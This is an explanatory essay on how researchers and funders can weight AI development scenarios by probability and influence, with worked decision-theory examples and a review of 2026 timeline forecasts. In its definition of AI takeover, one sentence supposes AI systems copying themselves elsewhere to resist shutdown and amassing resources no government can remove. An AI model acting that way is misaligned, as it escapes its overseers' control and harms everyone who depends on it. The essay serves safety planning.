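# Weighting AI scenarios by probability and influence

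## Choosing where to work when nobody knows which AI future is coming

Researchers, funders and policy staff trying to make advanced AI go well have to choose projects before they know how AI will develop. Some projects help only if the decisive changes come within a few years, and others only if they have time to mature. One way to choose is to weight each possible future by its probability multiplied by the difference the effort would make there. A cruder way is to pick a single future and plan for it.

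A funder may have to choose between two projects. In the first, a small team writes detailed plans for reducing the risks of advanced AI with existing techniques, so that AI companies could apply them at short notice. In the second, an organisation interests school and university students in the subject, and the students will need about ten years to become senior researchers or officials. If AI systems take over AI research within two or three years, the plans may be in use by then, but the students will still be studying. If that happens in the 2040s, the plans will be long out of date, but the students will hold senior positions. Both examples follow Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A researcher faces the same choice in deciding how to use her limited working years.

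### The terms

A scenario is one of a set of mutually exclusive ways AI development could go. For example, one scenario could be "AI systems take over AI research before 2028" and another "AI systems take over AI research between 2028 and 2035". If the second were "by 2035", it would include the first, and the probabilities would count some futures twice. The set must also cover futures in which this happens later or never, so that the probabilities add up to one. Where scenarios differ by date, their probabilities come from timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do all the programming at a leading AI company by the middle of 2028. Most people in the field would call that a short timeline.

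An action's expected value is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A vaccination campaign with a one in five chance of protecting 500 people, and otherwise protecting nobody, has an expected value of 100 people protected, although it will never protect exactly 100.

An action's results count only to the extent that the action caused them, so we need to compare them with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the action. Suppose a foundation pays for a security review that an AI company was going to buy for itself a month later. The foundation has bought only one month of better security, because the review would have happened anyway.

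Much work on AI safety aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. For example, the AI systems that run a company's data centres might copy themselves to machines elsewhere when staff try to shut them down, then acquire so much money and infrastructure that no government can dislodge them.

The last term is influence, which many writers call leverage. It is the change in value that a given effort would bring about if a given scenario holds. Suppose a year of one team's work would cut the chance of AI takeover from 20 to 19 per cent if AI systems automate AI research before 2028, but only from 10 to 9.9 per cent if they do so in the 2040s. If a takeover would be equally bad in both cases, the team has ten times as much influence in the early scenario. This ratio is the same however likely early automation is.

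### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters who publish AI timelines are often predicting different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has focused for most of this year on the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast this milestone in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Brendan Halstead added his own forecast when the project revised its model in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues turned to two harder milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts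 at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked them to forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

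| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 (all authors) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
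| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |

Differences between the milestones explain part of the spread, since a company might stop needing human programmers years before any system outdoes accountants, lawyers and managers at a tolerable price. But they cannot explain all of it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more ability than the institute's AGI, because it must beat the top experts rather than just a very good professional, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it far sooner. The price limit and the wait for the panel to agree may add some years to the institute's date, but it is hard to see how they could add two decades.

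The figures also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. A funder has to adjust these forecasts for the chance of a slowdown, which is not negligible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a voluntary slowdown, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Multiplying that 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance that the median implies gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from a panel do not strictly multiply.

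Individual forecasters change their minds quickly. The LessWrong post *a visualization of changing agi timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo reports that in April both moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier, his from late 2029 and Lifland's from early 2032. They did so largely because the length of software task AI systems can complete had been doubling faster than they had assumed. Their dates shifted only slightly further in August. Halstead then came to distrust his own model's confidence and lowered its probabilities from 70 to 60 per cent for January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 per cent for January 2035. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also moved his estimate earlier, though he uses a looser notion of AGI. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive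 by 2028*, he spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and now speaks of two to three.

The November shift was much larger, mainly because of one report. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the set, put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating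 AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the step that moved the forecasts most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers contrary evidence. It uses data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research work are far shorter than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so the two are largely describing different companies.

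The forecasting track record so far counts against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. The institute's own survey is a small example. Its panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a person between three and four hours, succeeding four times out of five. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Underestimating progress on a software benchmark does not prove that a forecaster is underestimating it for every office job, but it is a reason to treat 2050 with some suspicion.

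The choice of forecaster matters a great deal to the funder with two projects. If Lifland and colleagues are right and nobody slows development, AI systems will probably take over AI research before a student who starts university this year graduates. If the institute's median expert is right, that student has at least a three in four chance of working for a decade before AGI arrives, though AI research could be automated well before then.

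### Where the reasoning comes from

People compared actions across possible states of the world long before they worried about AI. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a decision in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences. He showed that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if weighting the value of each consequence by the probability of its state. Military and business planners used a less formal method. They wrote out a handful of detailed futures, often without probabilities, and asked how a plan would fare in each. Card players who are losing count their "outs", the cards still to come that could win the game, and play to profit if one turns up.

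The question became pressing in AI policy when influential people began to find early dates for powerful AI credible. In March 2025 Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, worried in his newsletter *Import AI 405* about policies that make sense only if powerful AI comes soon. Until then he had advocated "no regret" actions, which help whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040: independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He doubted that these would be enough if it arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. The stronger measures he considered all had downsides if the early date proved wrong. Extreme security would make work in the laboratories miserable and slow progress, and compulsory testing before release could provoke a backlash. Loud public warnings about a particular misuse might lead policymakers to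 ignore later ones.

Over the following year, the debate turned to whether early scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. Those in favour argued that fewer people are preparing for an early arrival and that it carries a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought called this case incomplete in its January 2026 note. Lifland and colleagues write that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially.

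### Two rules for choosing

The first rule weights all the scenarios. The person choosing lists them, estimates the probability of each, and estimates how much influence each available action would have in each one. For every action she then multiplies probability by influence, scenario by scenario, and adds up the products:

expected impact of an action = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × influence of the action in it)

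She takes the action with the largest total.

The second is the act-as-if rule. She picks one scenario, ignores the rest, and takes the action that would be best if that scenario were certain. The rule doesn't specify how she picks. She might choose the most probable scenario, the one in which her efforts would achieve the most, or the one in which probability multiplied by achievement is highest.

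Under the act-as-if rule, a funder who selects automation before 2028 funds the plans, and one who selects the 2040s funds the work with students. The weighting rule takes longer to apply because the funder has to estimate what each project would achieve in every scenario, including those it wasn't designed for.

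## From expected value to a weight for each scenario

The weighting rule is an ordinary expected-value calculation minus the value of what would have happened anyway. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy, the year aboard has an expected value of 110, so she should go.

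She could also have compared the two options case by case. A year aboard is 100 better than staying at home if the boat is seaworthy and 80 worse if it isn't, so its expected advantage is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, the same as 110 − 100.

### Subtracting what would happen anyway

For a funder choosing projects, the AI scenarios replace the condition of the boat, and leaving a project unfunded replaces staying at home. Write p(s) for the probability of a scenario s, V(with, s) for how good the outcome would be in that scenario with the project, and V(without, s) for how good it would be without it. The expected value with the project is the sum of p(s) × V(with, s) over all scenarios. Without the project it is the sum of p(s) × V(without, s). If the project doesn't change how likely any scenario is, both sums contain the same probabilities, and the funder can subtract one from the other scenario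 by scenario:

expected impact = sum over all scenarios of p(s) × (V(with, s) − V(without, s))

The difference in the outer brackets is the project's influence in that scenario.

Anything that would happen with or without the project cancels out of its expected impact. Suppose a researcher gives a 60 per cent probability to a scenario in which the chance of a good outcome is 95 per cent whether or not she helps. She gives 10 per cent to another in which her work would raise that chance from 50 to 51 per cent. The first scenario adds 0.6 × 0 = 0 to her expected impact and the second adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points. So the first scenario gets no weight in her decision, even though it is more likely and however much she cares about what happens in it. The same is true of a scenario in which AI takeover is certain whatever anyone does.

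The calculation compares outcomes, so being the person who did the work doesn't count in itself. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine two people passing a pond where a child is drowning, with room for only one rescuer. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good, although Abdullah would be better at the rescue. If the child survives, Jacinta can say that she saved a life, but she made the outcome worse than if she had let Abdullah go.

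The meaning of "without the project" may be unclear, since a foundation that turns down one grant will usually make another. But the choice of baseline doesn't affect which project comes out best if the funder uses the same baseline for all of them, because she then subtracts the same number from every total.

### Two projects in three scenarios

Suppose AI systems take over AI research in one of three periods, Early, Middle or Late, where Late includes the possibility that they never do. A funder gives these scenarios probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She can pay for one of two equally expensive projects. Project A might be a set of safety plans that AI companies could apply immediately, and Project B a research programme that needs several years to produce results. The numbers are invented, and the payoffs measure, in arbitrary units, how much value each project adds to what would have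 happened anyway.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Project A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Project B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

Project A's expected impact is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.2, and Project B's is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. The funder should choose Project A, even though she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Project B would have more impact.

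Some funders would still prefer Project B because it achieves something in every scenario, whereas Project A has a 30 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues argue that this caution is in tension with benevolence. A funder who reasons this way is avoiding risk in the difference she makes herself, which may not make the world any safer. They also show that when several people who want the same good outcomes each reason this way, the result can be worse by their own standards. Maximising the expected difference avoids this problem.

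Caution about the state of the world could even favour Project A. If Early is the most dangerous of the three scenarios, Project A helps most when things are going worst, like insurance.

### When the project changes the probabilities

The subtraction relied on the assumption that the project doesn't change the probabilities. Thoma points out that an action can make a state more or less likely. Moving onto the boat might make it more likely to be seaworthy, perhaps because the owner would repair it. Suppose she puts the chance that it is seaworthy at 40 per cent before she has decided, but at 60 per cent if she moves aboard. A year on the boat is worth 92 at the first figure, so she stays at home, and 128 at the second, so she goes. The second calculation is right because it uses the chance she would face on the boat.

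Some AI projects are meant to change the probabilities. A campaign to pause frontier development, for example, tries to make an early arrival of powerful AI less likely. Others may change them by accident. Toby Ord's *broad timelines* is an essay on planning when the arrival date of powerful AI is very uncertain. In a comment on it, one reader complains that Anthropic and other companies argue that powerful AI may come soon and that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then advance the frontier.

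When a project changes the probabilities, the funder needs a second term:

expected impact = sum of (new probability × influence) + sum of (change in probability × value without the project)

Suppose Project A places safety staff inside AI companies, and their work also speeds up AI research enough to move five percentage points of probability from Middle to Early. Without the project, the outcome would be worth 40 in Early and 60 in Middle. The first term is now 0.35 × 6 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.45. The second is 0.05 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = −1. Project A's expected impact falls to 1.45, below Project B's 1.8. A funder who updated the probabilities but forgot the second term would think the side effect had improved the project, because 2.45 is more than 2.2.

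Decision theorists have two ways to deal with this. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the probability of each state given the action, as in the second boat calculation. Savage instead required states to be described so that the chooser's actions don't affect their probabilities. A funder could follow Savage by sorting futures by how hard AI research is to automate, which no grant can change, and treating the date of automation as one of the results. That would be tidier, but most published forecasts are about dates. A small project's effect on dates is usually negligible, and Projects A and B in the table have no effect on them.

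### Leverage weights

A funder can use expected impact to choose between projects, but it doesn't directly identify the scenario that deserves most of her attention. To find that scenario, she can calculate a leverage weight for each one by multiplying its probability by her influence in it, then dividing by the sum of these products over all scenarios. The division makes the weights add up to 100 per cent.

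Influence varies from project to project, so she has to decide which project's payoff to use. One convention is to take the best payoff available in each scenario. These are 6 in Early from Project A, and 3 in Middle and 1 in Late from Project B. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3, which add up to 3.3. Dividing each product by 3.3 gives weights of 55 per cent for Early, 36 per cent for Middle and 9 per cent for Late. Early has one and a half times the weight of Middle, though it is less likely, and six times the weight of Late, which is equally likely.

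The weights depend on the ratios between payoffs, so doubling every payoff would leave the weights unchanged. A funder who doesn't know how much good her money does in absolute terms can still calculate the weights if she can estimate its relative effect in each scenario, for example that it would do twice as much good in Early as in Middle.

The weights alone don't determine the best project, because a project designed for one scenario may also achieve something in another. To calculate a project's expected impact from the weights, the funder multiplies each scenario's weight by the fraction of that scenario's best payoff that the project achieves, adds up the results, and multiplies by 3.3. Project A achieves all of the best payoff in Early, a third of it in Middle and none in Late, so its expected impact is 3.3 × (0.55 + 0.12 + 0), or about 2.2, as before. The 3.3 is the impact the funder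 would achieve on average if she could find out which scenario holds before choosing a project.

The weights also depend on what she can do. If Project A weren't available, the best payoffs would be 1, 3 and 1, and the weight on Early would fall from 55 to 17 per cent, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

For the same reason, two people who agree on every probability can give the scenarios different weights. Suppose a school student accepts the probabilities in the table but could achieve nothing in Early, 1 in Middle and 3 in Late. Her weights are 0, 31 and 69 per cent. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, recommends that people at the leading AI companies or in key government posts focus more on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same beliefs about when AI will arrive.

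The weights also depend on the kind of resource someone can contribute. For reducing the risk of AI takeover, Forethought thinks influence is probably highest if AI research becomes fully automated two to ten years from now. Within that range, people who can do the work themselves have more influence if automation comes earlier, and funders have more if it comes later. A foundation and a researcher it funds could therefore both be right to use different weights.

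Delaney agrees that in theory people should weight the effects of their actions in each timeline by its likelihood, but his essay mostly lists general reasons to favour earlier or later dates. A reader replied that this leaves a lot of work to do before anyone can choose a project, and suggested a table with specific actions in the rows, timelines in the columns and a rough estimate of influence in each cell. The table for Projects A and B is a very small example.

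### Why a weight is not a forecast

Leverage weights are easy to mistake for probabilities because both are percentages that add up to 100. If someone asks the funder how likely Early is, she should say 30 per cent. Her leverage weight of 55 per cent also reflects how much her efforts would matter in that scenario, so it would be a bad guide for anyone else.

Suppose a second funder mistakes the 55 per cent for a forecast. He is choosing between a project that has an impact of 4 in Early and none otherwise, and one that has an impact of 2 in both Middle and Late. With the real probabilities, the first project has an expected impact of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the second 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so he should choose the second. If he uses 55 per cent for Early instead, he gets 2.2 and 0.9 and wrongly chooses the first. He has counted influence twice, once in the other funder's weights and again in his own impact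 estimates.

Having more influence in a scenario is also no reason to hope for it. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and must decide whether to join the rescue. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six more people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two more and one will still die. In deciding whether to go, Jon should give the severe case three times as much weight as an equally likely mild one. But it would be perverse of him to want the disaster to be severe, and his ability to save more people in a severe disaster is no evidence that this one is severe.

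The discussion of Ord's essay illustrates how a scenario's weight can differ from its probability. Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, and take seriously both an arrival within a few years and one much later. The first commenter accepts that the probabilities should cover a wide range but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. These views are consistent if most people would have much more influence in the early scenarios.

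Economists make a similar distinction. In a 2012 talk summarised in the Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks*, Narayana Kocherlakota, then the bank's president, argued that policymakers should base decisions on risk-neutral probabilities, which economists calculate from the prices of financial derivatives. These combine how likely a state of the economy is with how valuable an extra dollar would be in it. Suppose a recession and a boom are equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much in the recession. The risk-neutral probabilities are then 67 per cent for the recession and 33 per cent for the boom.

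Kocherlakota's example was a supervisor deciding whether to let large banks pay dividends. If markets later come under strain, the banks will badly need the money they have paid out, so the supervisor should give that possibility more weight than a purely statistical forecast would. She can use market prices to estimate how much more. There is no market for a year of AI safety research in 2028, so people who want leverage weights have to estimate the influence themselves.

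### Levin's distribution and the master's degree

Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, applied this kind of weighting to a career decision in June 2026. In *Timelines to what?*, he considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective in every year after she finished. The advantage would last until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her career would matter more.

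Levin starts with the simplest approach, which treats the median date for transformative AI as a deadline. If that date is the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Each year with the degree counts 1.4 times as much, and 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the two options tie. Levin then replaces the single date with a probability distribution, as Ord recommends, and the degree comes out slightly ahead.

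Levin next changes the distribution so that it measures what share of the decisions that matter most for AI's effects will fall in each period. These decisions are unlikely to fall all at once when AI reaches some milestone. People have probably made some of them already. They will make others shortly before or after AI systems become able to take over, and if humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI. Levin takes his shares from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who endorsed them in conversation: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 per cent later.

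These figures are each period's share of important decisions, averaged across possible futures, not the probabilities of AI arriving in each period. Levin reads Greenblatt as giving something like a 25 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031, which is noticeably earlier than these shares would suggest. A single future can contain important decisions in all four periods, so the periods aren't scenarios either. For example, the share before 2029 would be 15 per cent if half of all possible futures had 30 per cent of their important decisions before 2029 and the other half had none.

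Levin then multiplies each share by the relative influence of a given effort. He uses 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 for later, partly because he expects fewer people to be working on the problem if AI comes early. The products add up to about 103, and dividing each one by that total gives what he calls the "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage" distribution.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
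|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Levin warns that the multipliers may be completely wrong. He derived them crudely from an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey that asked a slightly different question. He describes the 3 as a multiplier for worlds with very short timelines but applies it to all important decisions before 2029, including those in futures where transformative AI arrives much later. If an effort has three times the influence only when transformative AI is close, 3 is too high for the period as a whole.

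The adjustment reverses the conclusion about the degree. This comparison excludes decisions after 2036, when the degree no longer makes a difference. Before the adjustment, the person who goes straight to work is active for 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 per cent of the important decisions. The student misses the first period but is 40 per cent more effective in the next two, so the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the adjusted shares, going straight to work scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60.

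The degree's lead was so small that a multiplier of 1.2 for the years before 2029 produces a tie, and anything higher favours the job. The multiplier of 1/3 doesn't affect the comparison, because the degree no longer matters by 2037. At Levin's figure of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to match the job.

Levin doesn't rule out master's degrees, which he regards as a fairly flexible investment that becomes quite useful if transformative AI doesn't arrive before 2029. He also suspects that the AI safety field may already be dividing its efforts roughly as his adjusted shares imply. His figures predate METR's study of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier. Someone who accepts those forecasts would probably put more than 15 per cent of the important decisions before 2029, which would leave the degree further behind in his comparison.

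Someone who expects slower progress could put only 5 per cent of the important decisions before 2029, 10 per cent in 2029–2032, 15 per cent in 2033–2036 and 70 per cent later. With Levin's multipliers, these invented shares become about 24, 16, 24 and 37 per cent, so the years before 2029 still get almost a quarter of the weight. The degree loses again, by about 56 to 64, but now only if the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 2.

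The assumption that the degree stops mattering after 2036 is important. If the 40 per cent advantage lasted indefinitely, the job would still come out comfortably ahead with Greenblatt's shares. With the slower shares, the degree would be ahead by about 7 per cent, even though Levin's multipliers make an effort before 2029 count nine times as much as one after 2036.

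## Why the same effort achieves more in some scenarios

Levin's comparison depended on a guess that an effort before 2029 does three times as much good as the same effort a few years later. Influence is stakes multiplied by tractability. The stakes are how much better the outcome is if people solve the problem than if they don't, and tractability is how much a given effort changes their chance of solving it. Either could produce a threefold difference. To see what affects tractability, suppose the stakes are the same in every scenario.

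In the example with Projects A and B, success might be worth 200 more than failure in all three scenarios. Project A's payoffs of 6, 1 and 0 then mean that it raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points in Early, half a point in Middle and nothing in Late. The same money could achieve less in Middle than in Early because the plans are less useful by then, or because equally useful plans make less difference to the chance of success.

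### The success curve

Nobody knows how much work it would take to prevent AI takeover. Suppose people will succeed if their total effort passes some unknown threshold. If they have done very little, they are probably far short of it, and a little more work will hardly matter. If they have done a great deal, they have probably passed it already. Extra work is most likely to make the difference somewhere in between. A graph of the chance of success against total effort is therefore shaped like an S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

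The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function. If q is the present chance of success, a small push along the horizontal axis changes it by

change in q = size of the push × q × (1 − q)

If q is the chance of success, q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 50 per cent, 0.09 when it is 10 per cent and about 0.01 when it is 1 per cent. So effort that adds one percentage point to a 50 per cent chance adds 0.36 points to a 10 per cent chance and 0.04 points to a 1 per cent chance. The same effort also achieves little when success is already very likely, because q(1 − q) is the same at 90 per cent as at 10 per cent.

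The effects of larger pushes are easier to follow using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a logistic curve, a given push multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever on the curve it starts.

| Chance of success now | q(1 − q) | After a push that multiplies the odds by 1.5 | After a push that multiplies the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.5% | 9.2% |
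| 10% | 0.09 | 14.3% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 60.0% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The smaller push gains most at 50 per cent. The larger push gains slightly more at 10 per cent than at 50, because it moves the scenario through the steep part of the curve. A single researcher should therefore prefer scenarios of moderate difficulty, other things being equal, but a government with a very large programme might achieve more in a scenario that now looks bad.

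A starting chance of success near 50 per cent is only a modest advantage unless the alternative is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Between 20 and 80 per cent, q(1 − q) varies only from 0.16 to 0.25. For the starting chance alone to explain why Project A achieves six times as much in Early as in Middle, the chance in Middle would have to be below about 4 per cent or above about 96 per cent. It is more likely that the push itself is smaller in Middle, because plans based on today's techniques would be partly out of date by then.

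### If the curve has another shape

The logistic curve is an assumption. Nobody can test it by rerunning the arrival of powerful AI with different amounts of safety work, and other shapes are just as easy to argue for.

Suppose each extra safety check catches a tenth of the dangerous faults that earlier checks missed, and so removes a tenth of the remaining risk. An extra check then adds 9 percentage points to a 10 per cent chance of success, 5 points to a 50 per cent chance and only 1 point to a 90 per cent chance. Under this assumption, an extra check achieves the most in the most dangerous scenario.

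Suppose success requires both a safety technique that works and a company that is willing to use it. Research that raises the chance of finding the technique by 10 percentage points adds 8 points to the chance of success if the company is 80 per cent likely to use it, but only 2 points if the company is 20 per cent likely to. Research therefore achieves most where the other requirement is already likely to be met.

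Even on an S-shaped curve, a 50 per cent chance of success doesn't guarantee that anyone can change the odds. Safety researchers might be about as far along as they need to be, in which case a few more months of testing could determine whether they succeed. Or the problem might be either trivial or impossible, with nobody able to tell which, in which case no amount of testing would help. The less people know about the threshold for success, the flatter the curve and the smaller the effect of additional work. Effort achieves more in scenarios where the threshold probably lies close to what people can manage.

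### Affectable worlds

The post *Different senses of alignment by default* calls these "affectable worlds". It sorts possible worlds by how hard alignment is, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. In the first group, advanced AI turns out to be well behaved more or less automatically. In the second, companies solve the problem because customers want safe products. In the third, solving it also takes ordinary levels of concern from employees and the public. In the fourth, called Tractable Alignment, all this is insufficient, but extra research, stronger regulation and unusual care inside AI companies would be enough. In the last group, catastrophe is likely unless governments drastically restrict AI development.

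The author thinks work can affect the outcome most in the Tractable Alignment scenario. In easier scenarios people would probably solve the problem without a special effort, and in the hardest ones alignment research isn't enough. He therefore concentrates on Tractable Alignment, although he thinks it is slightly less than 50 per cent likely. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, similarly told Greenblatt in an interview that people should generally work on scenarios of medium tractability.

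The argument is partly true by definition, because the author defines Tractable Alignment as the case where special effort is necessary and sufficient. The argument leaves open how likely such worlds are and how close to the threshold people will get. How much effort can achieve also depends on the kind of work. The author regards the hardest worlds as relatively intractable because countries would have to agree on restrictions and enforce them. Someone who sees the recent calls for a slowdown by heads of AI companies as a sign that such an agreement is possible might think that diplomats, rather than alignment researchers, could have quite a lot of influence in those worlds.

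Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how much results improve when spending changes from a constant rate to the best schedule. With AGI expected around 2030, the improvement is at least 38 per cent if the safety problem is easy, 39 per cent if it is of medium difficulty and 12 per cent if it is hard. These gains come from spending the same money at better times, so they don't measure what an additional dollar would achieve.

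### The case for early scenarios

If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, only people who already work on AI safety, or can start very soon, will be able to help. If this happens in 2045, people who are now at primary school could help too. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because he expected extra work on a risk to bring diminishing returns and more people to work on these risks in the future.

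Suppose 1,000 people will be working on the problem if automation arrives early, and 10,000 if it arrives late. A team of ten would make up 1 per cent of the workforce in the early scenario and 0.1 per cent in the late one. In the early scenario, the team is also more likely to try something the others haven't.

People also know more about the conditions in which an early automation would happen. Forethought thinks that if it comes by the end of 2027, it will very likely happen in the United States, at one of today's leading companies. By 2035, other companies or a government project might have overtaken them, and by 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. So a researcher who tests a safety method on today's models can be fairly confident it will apply to the models of 2027, and an adviser who spends a year getting to know the right officials will probably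 find many of them still in their posts then.

Many AI safety researchers work at or with the leading AI companies, so their ideas are more likely to be used. Forethought expects this access to decline if the field grows crowded, governments take control of AI projects, or development shifts to China. It is discussing efforts to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, but access to the companies should also help prevent takeover.

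The shortage of people could instead mean that an early scenario is at the flat bottom of the success curve, where a few more people would achieve almost nothing. *Success without dignity* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows from its present size and influence. But if that chance is 10 per cent, early work on a logistic curve would still have little more than a third of the effect it would have at 50 per cent, where the curve is steepest. At 40 per cent, it would have almost as much effect as at 50.

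In early scenarios, a lot of useful work would also take too long to finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparations such as evaluation standards and monitoring infrastructure, but warns that many may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. Hiring more people cannot always make up for the lost years. Ord compares research to building a skyscraper, where the builders must finish one storey before they can start on the next. He is unsure how much AI safety research has to happen in sequence. The more of it that does, the less anyone can still change in an early scenario, even if few people are working on AI safety.

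### The case for later scenarios

If automation comes later, people have more time to build up resources. They can invest money or spend it on recruitment, train new researchers, and use earlier results to decide which questions are worth pursuing. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would be about 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years, the gap between automation in 2027 and automation in 2035, and about 5.6 to 56 times as large after eighteen years.

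The upper figure is hard to believe. Forethought says only that growth at a similar pace over the next 10 to 20 years is not implausible, and it notes that the movement could fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its money. The 25 per cent would already have to account for those risks.

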